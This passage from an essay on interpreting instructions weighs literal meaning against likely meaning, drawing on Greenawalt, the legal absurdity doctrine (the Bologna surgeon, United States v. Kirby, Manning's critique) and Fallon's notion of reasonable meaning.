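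Children are also lenient in the opposite case, when someone breaks the words of a rule but respects its purpose. Jessica Bregant, Isabel Wellbery and Alex Shaw reported this in a 2019 article whose title begins "Crime but not punishment?" According to Parece and colleagues' summary, children become more lenient toward such rule-breaking between the ages of four and nine. The first chapter of Bregant's doctoral thesis, *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment* (2018), seems to be an earlier version of the article. In the chapter's first study, children heard a story in which a teacher announces a rule to keep books clean and a boy breaks it. Bregant asked them whether he had broken the rule and, separately, how much they disapproved of what he did.

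In her other studies, the leniency didn't depend on children assuming different outcomes or on the rule-breaker having been careful. Children also judged identical actions differently when the rule had a different purpose.

If lighter blame for a loophole shows that an instruction's words have authority, by the same reasoning lighter blame for a harmless breach shows that its purpose has authority. We can't infer what the instruction means from either result, because people can excuse a child whether or not the child broke the rule.

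The words may also affect who is to blame for a misunderstanding. Georgia would probably accept some of the blame if Kent shopped on Monday because she wrote "Monday" by mistake. The girl's mother may similarly think she should have told the girl to put the toys in the box. She can accept that her wording left a loophole and still truthfully say that her daughter knew what she meant.

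## Is there a principled line between literal and likely meaning?

Few defenders of literal meaning will insist on it when there is a bear in the room. A more moderate view, which came up with the coach's order, is that an instruction has its literal meaning unless that meaning is obviously out of place, so in doubtful cases readers should follow the literal meaning. Greenawalt expects literalists to retreat to this view, and in his essay on rules he imagines Schauer defending a version of it. His Schauer argues that everyone can tell "I'm freezing" isn't literal, but that rules are rarely figurative, so readers should normally take them literally. Greenawalt answers that "Don't go out at night" isn't figurative either, and it still doesn't seem to cover a house fire.

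This fallback lets the child leave her room and lets strangers rely on the words of a notice the rest of the time. Greenawalt has two arguments against it.

### Unintended meanings and degrees of certainty

One is his objection about the coach's order. With its steps separated, it goes like this:

1. On the fallback, an instruction has its literal meaning whenever a speaker could sensibly have meant that.
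2. Sometimes the literal meaning would have been sensible, but the speaker meant something else and her hearers all understood her.
3. An instruction doesn't have a meaning that nobody intended and nobody understood.
4. So the fallback is wrong.

The example of the toys on the bed fits the second premise. A mother could reasonably want only a bare floor, so the literal meaning makes sense, but she and her daughter both know she wanted the toys put away.

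A defender can escape by taking "obviously out of place" to mean "obviously not what the speaker meant". The fallback then gives the right result for the toys. In fact it agrees with ordinary meaning wherever hearers are sure what the speaker meant, and differs only where they think a nonliteral reading is more likely but aren't certain of it. Greenawalt's other argument applies to this version:

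1. On the fallback, literal meaning gives way once it is certain enough that the speaker meant something else.
2. Certainty comes in degrees.
3. A defender of the fallback needs a reason to choose one degree and not another.
4. Neither the words of an instruction nor the idea of literal meaning provides such a reason.
5. So the fallback has no principled place to draw the line.

There are principled reasons for two positions on when a hearer should depart from the literal meaning. On the first, the hearer chooses the more likely of two possible readings, so the threshold is a probability of one half. But literal meaning then has no special authority, because the hearer is just looking for the likely meaning. On the second, the hearer never departs from the literal meaning, however certain they are that the speaker meant something else. This is strict literalism. Those who defend literal meaning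 as a fallback need a threshold somewhere between these two and must explain where it lies.

### The earlier cases side by side

The table gives rough judgments, except for the two percentages from Kent's errands.

| Case | Literal result | Likely understanding | How sure the hearer can be | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear in the bedroom | Stay | Leave | Practically certain | Very high if she stays |
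| "Shop at 3:00 a.m." | Go at night | Go in the afternoon | Nearly certain | A wasted trip |
| Toys on the bed | Allowed | Not allowed | Nearly certain | Small |
| Guide dog in the restaurant | Keep it out | Let it in | Fairly sure | A blind customer goes elsewhere |
| "Shop on Monday" | Monday | Tuesday | 55% | Small, but higher for a wrong correction |
| Insulin on Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 95% | Very high if she meant Monday |
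| Easy shot, three points ahead | Don't shoot | Depends on the coach | Often not very | Possibly the game |
| Misspoken play number | The weaker play | The better play | Certain, for Cheryl alone | High if one player departs |
| Gun traded for cocaine | Extra punishment | Disputed | The justices split six to three | Thirty years in prison |

Hearers can be much surer about the bear, the time of day, the toys and the guide dog than Kent is about Monday. Thresholds of 65% and 80% would probably give the same result in all four cases. This supports the fallback, because it suggests that the exact position of the line seldom matters.

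But the hearer's certainty doesn't determine what they should do. Cheryl should follow a play number even though she is sure it is wrong, and Kent should depart from a note about insulin even though it is probably right.

### A vague boundary is still a boundary

A literalist can reply that Greenawalt asks for too much precision. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but three grains don't make one and a truckload does. The distinction between literal and likely meaning could likewise be real even if its boundary is blurred. Greenawalt can hardly object, since he thinks there are clear cases of complying with an instruction and clear cases of following only its spirit, with no sharp line between them.

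The reply works against anyone who rejects the fallback just because its boundary is vague, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nothing puts the boundary in one region of the scale rather than another. For a word like "tall", usage determines that region. Saikrishna Prakash (2026), in *The Inconvenience Doctrine*, points out that "tall" is vaguer for buildings than for people, since a tall building may have ten stories or 163. Even so, English speakers know roughly which buildings to call tall, and that height is what counts.

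How people talk about instructions doesn't support a similar threshold of certainty. If Kent were 70% sure that Georgia meant Tuesday, he would say, "This probably means Tuesday." He wouldn't say, despite his doubt, that the note means Monday. If he then found an old note that made him 95% sure, he would think he had better evidence of what Georgia's note had meant all along, not that its meaning had changed.

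Jurors in a criminal trial may convict only if they are sure, and this standard is workable even though nobody can say exactly how sure they have to be. The standard is for deciding when to convict, and whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on how sure the jurors are. The fallback similarly makes sense as a standard for deciding when to act on a nonliteral reading, but it is much less convincing as an account of what the instruction means.

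The literalist's best answer is that meaning, unlike guilt, has to be public. Davidson thought that a speaker can give a word a new meaning only if she believes the hearer has adequate clues to it. If that is right, the clarity of the clues helps determine what her words mean, and the vagueness of "adequate" does no harm. But "adequate" presumably means adequate for a hearer to recognize what she means, and clues that make a reading 70% likely will often be enough for that. A literalist who wants a stricter test needs another reason for it.

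Judges need a way to settle doubtful cases. Greenawalt cites the linguist and lawyer Lawrence Solan, who observes that legal institutions press for yes-or-no answers even where concepts have no definite boundary. A theorist can say that a rule has several meanings or no definite one, but a judge has to decide whether it covers the defendant. If she finds two readings equally likely, following the words is a reasonable way to break the tie, and neither of Greenawalt's arguments counts against doing so.

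### A threshold chosen for its benefits

People often draw a line somewhere because having one is useful. Turning eighteen doesn't make a person fit to vote, but a fixed voting age saves officials from examining every voter's judgment. Schauer's reasons for having rules could similarly support a fixed threshold for departing from an instruction's literal meaning.

A threshold could even help determine what instructions mean if speaker and hearer both knew about it. Suppose Georgia and Kent agree that he will follow her notes exactly unless he is certain she has made a mistake. Their agreement is a standing instruction about how to read her notes. In a footnote, Greenawalt accepts that an instruction's meaning may depend on more general instructions, or on a deeper understanding of who has authority over what. Georgia would probably also write more carefully, so her words would be better evidence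 of what she wanted.

This is a good argument for having a threshold, but the best threshold will differ from one practice to another. A family may want a low one and a tax office a high one. So the argument doesn't provide a single line for instructions in general, and it gives no reason to read literally where nobody has adopted such a practice.

A threshold of certainty is also harder to apply than a voting age, because officials can't check how clear a sentence is the way they can check a birth certificate. In *United States v. Fisher* (1805), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave the federal government first claim on the assets of an insolvent "revenue officer, or other person" who owed it money. As Prakash recounts, Chief Justice John Marshall thought "other person" undoubtedly covered everyone, while Justice Bushrod Washington thought the rest of the law showed that Congress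 meant only other officials. Even if both justices had agreed to follow a law's words unless the words were clearly wrong, they would still have disagreed about the case.

### The surgeon and the sheriff

Lawyers have been trying to draw this line for centuries. The traditional example, which the German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf discussed in the seventeenth century, is a law of Bologna that severely punished "whoever drew blood in the streets". A man fell down in the street in a fit, and a surgeon opened one of his veins, which was the treatment at the time. The law was held not to apply to the surgeon, but only "after long debate", according to the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. The result may seem obvious mainly because everyone now knows how the case came out.

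English courts called their version the *golden rule*. In *Grey v Pearson* (1857), Lord Wensleydale said judges should follow the grammatical and ordinary sense of the words unless that would lead to absurdity or to inconsistency with the rest of the document. They may then modify that sense enough to avoid the problem, "but no farther".

This covers two different kinds of case. In *R v Allen* (1872), the law of bigamy punished a married person who "shall marry" someone else. Since a married person can't validly marry again, nobody could commit the crime if "marry" meant contracting a valid marriage. The court took it to mean going through a marriage ceremony, which the word can mean. In *Adler v George* (1964), a law prohibited obstructing the armed forces "in the vicinity of" a military base, and Adler had done so inside one. The court read the phrase as "in or in the vicinity of", which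 added words to the law, whereas the court in *Allen* chose between senses of a word already there. Levin, Segal and Stanford make a similar distinction between using absurdity to resolve an ambiguity and using it to nullify a statute's text. Only the second kind of case tests the fallback, because in the first a literal sense is still available.

In the United States, the leading case is *United States v. Kirby* (1868). A federal law made it a crime to "knowingly and wilfully" obstruct the mail or anyone carrying it. Kirby, a Kentucky sheriff, had a warrant to arrest a mail carrier named Farris for murder. Kirby took Farris off a steamboat while Farris was carrying the mail, and federal prosecutors charged Kirby with obstructing it. Read literally, the law apparently made it a crime to arrest a mail carrier for murder while he was carrying the mail.

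Justice Stephen Field wrote that courts should limit general terms so that they don't lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence", and should presume that the legislature intended such exceptions. He cited the surgeon's case and an old English ruling that a law against breaking out of prison didn't apply to a prisoner who escaped from a fire, since nobody should hang him "because he would not stay to be burnt". The same reasoning could apply to the teenager on the lawn at two in the morning.

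Veronica Dougherty (1994), in *Absurdity and the Limits of Literalism*, describes the resulting *absurdity doctrine* as permission for a court to ignore a statute's plain words when they would require an absurd result in a particular situation. Field didn't define "absurd", and lawyers before and after him have disagreed widely about how bad a result has to be:

- Marshall, writing about the Constitution in *Sturges v. Crowninshield* (1819), required a result "so monstrous that all mankind would, without hesitation, unite in rejecting the application".
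- Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, in *Reading Law* (2012), would allow a court to correct only an obvious technical error in a particular word or phrase. Law & Liberty's *Mike Ramsey on Scalia and the Absurdity Rule* quotes their view that the doctrine doesn't cover a drafter's failure to appreciate a provision's effects, and doubts that this limit goes back to the time of the Constitution.
- Michael Cicchini, in *The New Absurdity Doctrine*, wants courts never to be spectators of "unfairness or stupidity".

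Scalia and Garner's limit would exclude the doctrine's own traditional example. The drafters of the Bologna law failed to think of surgeons, which is not a clerical error. A reviewer of their book in Democracy Journal thinks their approach would also let an impeached vice president preside over his own trial. The Constitution puts the vice president in charge of the Senate, which tries impeachments, and requires someone else to preside only when the president is on trial.

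This disagreement is good evidence for Greenawalt's argument about certainty, because lawyers have tried for centuries to settle on a test and still agree only on easy examples.

The doctrine also depends on how bad the result is, and a literal reading can be clearly wrong without being absurd. Someone could reasonably want toys off the floor and not care where they go. A rule that corrected only absurd results would therefore still allow the girl's loophole, even though she knows exactly what her mother meant.

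### Manning's attack on the doctrine

John Manning (2003), in *The Absurdity Doctrine*, argues that courts should give the doctrine up. Its usual justification, as he describes it, goes roughly as follows:

1. Legislators have limited time and foresight, so general language sometimes produces results they didn't anticipate.
2. If a result conflicts with values that society widely shares, the legislators must not have anticipated it.
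3. They would not have intended it if they had considered it.
4. So a court that avoids the result carries out the legislature's will.

Manning mainly objects to the assumption about what legislators would have intended. A bill may have needed its exact wording to pass, for reasons nobody can now discover. Suppose bakers and florists each want their vans exempted from a ban on vehicles in the park, and neither group will support the other's exemption. The council passes a ban with no exemptions because that is the only version a majority will accept. If a court later exempts the bakers because it finds the ban silly, it gives them something they failed to win from the council. Manning concludes that when courts appeal to the legislature's intentions in this way, they risk undoing bargains that legislators actually made.

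The objection is strong for bakers' vans but much weaker for the surgeon. It is hard to imagine anyone in Bologna voting for the law only if it punished surgeons who treated people in the street. A bargain is plausible when somebody would gain from the odd result, and the more absurd the result, the harder it is to find such a person.

A follower of Manning could also answer that courts can usually reach sensible results without the doctrine. Manning accepts that readers should understand a text as a reasonable person familiar with the relevant social and linguistic conventions would. People normally talk about drawing blood when describing a fight, so such a reader might not take the phrase to cover medical treatment. Kirby's lawyers could argue that a sheriff who sets out to arrest a murder suspect isn't "wilfully" obstructing the mail, and Field partly relied on this. The law also has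 general defenses, such as the one for people who break into a cabin during a blizzard. Manning recognizes that these methods avoid only some absurdities, and he would have courts accept the rest unless they violate the Constitution.

This answer helps Manning but not the literalist. It works because reasonable readers already understand that the law of Bologna doesn't cover the surgeon, so it replaces the absurdity doctrine with ordinary meaning.

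Manning also thinks it would violate basic assumptions of the American constitutional structure for courts to claim their own power to avoid absurd results, whatever the legislature intended. Courts usually uphold even a foolish law against a constitutional challenge if it has any rational basis, so it would be inconsistent for them to rewrite the same law when interpreting it.

Jim Huang, in *Rationalizing Absurdity* (2024), uses the same comparison to defend the doctrine. American courts often choose a reading of a statute that avoids a possible conflict with the Constitution. Huang proposes that they treat the absurdity doctrine as a weak form of this practice, tied to the requirement that laws be rational. This gives judges a legal basis for avoiding absurd results and for deciding where to draw the line. But that basis comes from constitutional law, so it doesn't apply to a parent or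 a coach, who may give irrational instructions within their authority.

Some scholars object that Manning relies on a disputed economic picture of lawmaking, in which self-interested groups compete for benefits. Others try to fit the doctrine into textualism. As Huang summarizes them, Andrew Gold would allow it only where the plain meaning contradicts any reasonable idea of what Congress intended, while Linda Jellum distinguishes *general* absurdity, where a law makes no sense for anyone, from *specific* absurdity, where a sensible law gives an absurd result in particular circumstances, and thinks textualists could more easily accept the general kind. The surgeon's case is one of specific absurdity, so a textualist who followed her distinction would need another reason not to punish him.

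Manning's argument about bargains doesn't apply to most of the instructions in the earlier cases. The parent didn't negotiate the wording of "Go to your room" with anyone, so making an exception for bears upsets no compromise. If his argument gives a reason to follow the literal wording, it does so only for texts that came out of a bargain.

### When bad results raise doubts about meaning

Before anyone spoke of an absurdity doctrine, American lawyers used what Prakash calls the Inconvenience Doctrine. By the end of the eighteenth century, interpreters applying it first considered a law's words, context, subject matter and spirit. They used the consequences to settle the law's meaning only if it was still doubtful. Those consequences had to be harmful but didn't have to be absurd.

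Prakash, who used to think that consequences had nothing to do with meaning, suspects that interpreters didn't always keep these steps apart. Doubt and inconvenience both come in degrees, and people seem to have found the law uncertain more readily when the result was worse. Modern judges may do the same. Laura Dove, in *Absurdity in Disguise* (2019), argues that judges who dislike the result of a statute's ordinary meaning often declare the statute ambiguous, which lets them avoid the result without openly invoking the absurdity doctrine. She blames textualism because it has made judges reluctant to admit that they consider results.

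These practices suggest a sliding scale, where interpreters depart from the literal meaning more readily as the literal result gets worse. There are two ways to justify this, and the earlier cases show why we should keep them separate.

A terrible result can be evidence of what the speaker meant. Hardly anyone would want to punish the surgeon, so the lawmakers probably didn't mean to. James Madison seems to have had this in mind when he said that arguments from inconvenience were intended "only to throw light upon what was meant". Used this way, a bad result makes the literal reading less likely to be right, but it doesn't lower the threshold.

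A terrible result can also be a reason for caution. In the insulin case, the danger made a slip more harmful but no more likely. The formula for Kent's errands allows for this, and it gives a principled line because the line's position depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

That line is for deciding how to act, and it can't also settle what the words mean. Suppose two drivers read the same badly worded parking sign, and both think it 80% likely that they may park there. One would face a small fine if they were wrong. The other is carrying an organ to a hospital and can't risk being towed. The first should probably park and the second should look for another space. But they agree about what the sign probably means, and nobody would say that it permits only one of them to park.

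The threshold may also depend on who is deciding. Cass Sunstein's *Avoiding Absurdity?* (2002) argues that government agencies should have more freedom than courts to depart from a statute's literal text, because they know the subject better and are more accountable to voters. If Sunstein is right, an agency may properly make an exception that a court should refuse to make on its own. Here too, the statute's meaning stays the same, and the difference is in who has authority to act on a reading.

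### Fallon's reasonable meaning

If no threshold works as an account of meaning, perhaps we should drop thresholds and say that an instruction's meaning is its best reading, all things considered. Richard Fallon's *The Meaning of Legal "Meaning"* (2015) contains the closest notion to this.

Fallon imagines that the owner of a large private estate opens it as a park, puts up a notice that no vehicles are allowed, and hires a gatekeeper. When a visitor has a heart attack, the gatekeeper turns the ambulance away and the visitor dies. The gatekeeper tells the owner that she did as instructed. The owner might reply that no reasonable person would have understood the instruction that way.

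Fallon calls the meaning a reasonable person would give an instruction its *reasonable meaning*. He separates it from the intended meaning because the owner who put up the notice may have been thinking only of cars that people drive for pleasure. If nobody had ambulances in mind at the time, her intentions and her readers' expectations may not settle whether the notice applies to them. Fallon thinks it can then help to consider how morally and practically reasonable each reading is.

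Reasonable meaning needs no threshold, since it gives the literal reading no priority over the others. But people may give unreasonable instructions and mean them. A coach may want no shots at all when any sensible coach would want Cheryl to take hers. If her order means whatever it would be wisest to do, she can't give a foolish order, however clearly she speaks. Fallon sees this problem and says we have good reasons to distinguish what a thoughtful person would have said from what someone actually said. He also cites Philip Frickey's worry that a judge who asks what reasonable people would have wanted will think of herself, the reasonable person she knows best.

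Fallon therefore treats reasonable meaning as one of six senses of "meaning" and chooses among them according to the interests at stake. In another version of his story, the gatekeeper has let an ice cream truck in every summer and the owner has never objected. A substitute gatekeeper then has to decide whether to admit it. Fallon thinks it plausible that the notice has come to mean "No vehicles except ice cream trucks", even if it once excluded them. His approach seems sensible for a park, but it doesn't tell us in advance when to follow the literal words. Fallon has given up looking for a line that would, which supports Greenawalt's view.

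In *No ambulances in the park?*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, William Baude and Stephen Sachs agree that the ambulance should go in but deny that this has much to do with meaning. Suppose the gatekeeper lets an ambulance in, and the owner later asks her, "Any vehicles in the park today?" If she answered no, she would be lying. Baude and Sachs infer that the ambulance is a vehicle in the notice's sense. They attribute the exception to a social norm about following instructions, under which an emergency excuses people from nearly any order, whatever its wording, and would have excused Kent from fetching soupmeat.

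The lie test shows less than they think. If a parent asks, "Were you in your room for the whole fifteen minutes?", the child who fled the bear has to say no. If the parent asks, "Did you disobey me?", she can also honestly say no. An honest answer to the owner's question shows what "vehicle" means, which isn't disputed. It doesn't show what the instruction required.

Their point about wording is better. The exceptions for bears, fires and heart attacks are so alike that a general norm may well explain all of them. But that norm doesn't explain why a request to teach the children a game excludes gambling with dice, or why Kent should go out in the afternoon when Georgia wrote "3:00 a.m." in her note. Neither case involves an emergency, and we have to ask what this speaker meant by these words.

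### Whether ordinary meaning needs a line too

Literalists can fairly ask whether ordinary meaning offers a more principled line. It depends on what a reasonable hearer would understand, and someone has to decide how much of the situation this hearer knows. Once we start adding details, it is hard to stop, a difficulty Greenawalt describes as "pressure towards specific context."

The ordinary meaning of the note about Monday could depend on how much the reasonable hearer knows. In another footnote, Greenawalt describes three such hearers. The first knows everything Kent knows about Georgia's slips and reaches Kent's conclusion. The second knows only about their past dealings over soupmeat and may take "Monday" literally. The third knows more than Kent, perhaps because Kent has just started work or is slow to draw conclusions.

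Scott Soames, a philosopher of language, thinks there is usually a fact about what a speaker has asserted. As Fallon reports his view, the assertion is roughly what a reasonable hearer would take her to convey and commit herself to, given her words and the features of the context that everyone involved can know. Andrei Marmor, a philosopher of law and language, adds that literal, intended and reasonable meanings are parts of the assertion rather than alternatives. Fallon finds the idea strikingly open-ended, since the parts can conflict. Soames limits the context because people can't communicate by means of facts that only one of them knows. This excludes what the coach told her husband, but it doesn't settle whether Georgia's habit of confusing days counts if Kent has noticed it and she hasn't.

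Ordinary meaning has a vague boundary too, but it is easier to defend than the fallback. Its boundary follows from its purpose of guiding the person who receives the instruction. It also needs no special degree of certainty, because a hearer looking for the likely meaning can take whichever reading the evidence favors.

The fallback requires the same judgments as ordinary meaning, plus a threshold for how sure the reader must be. Kent can't tell whether the literal meaning of "Shop on Monday" is obviously wrong until he has worked out what Georgia probably meant, which requires deciding how much of what he knows about her is relevant. Only then can he decide whether he is sure enough to set her words aside. He may have good reasons to insist on being very sure, such as Georgia's temper or an understanding between them about her notes, but those reasons concern how he should act on the note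 once he has interpreted it.
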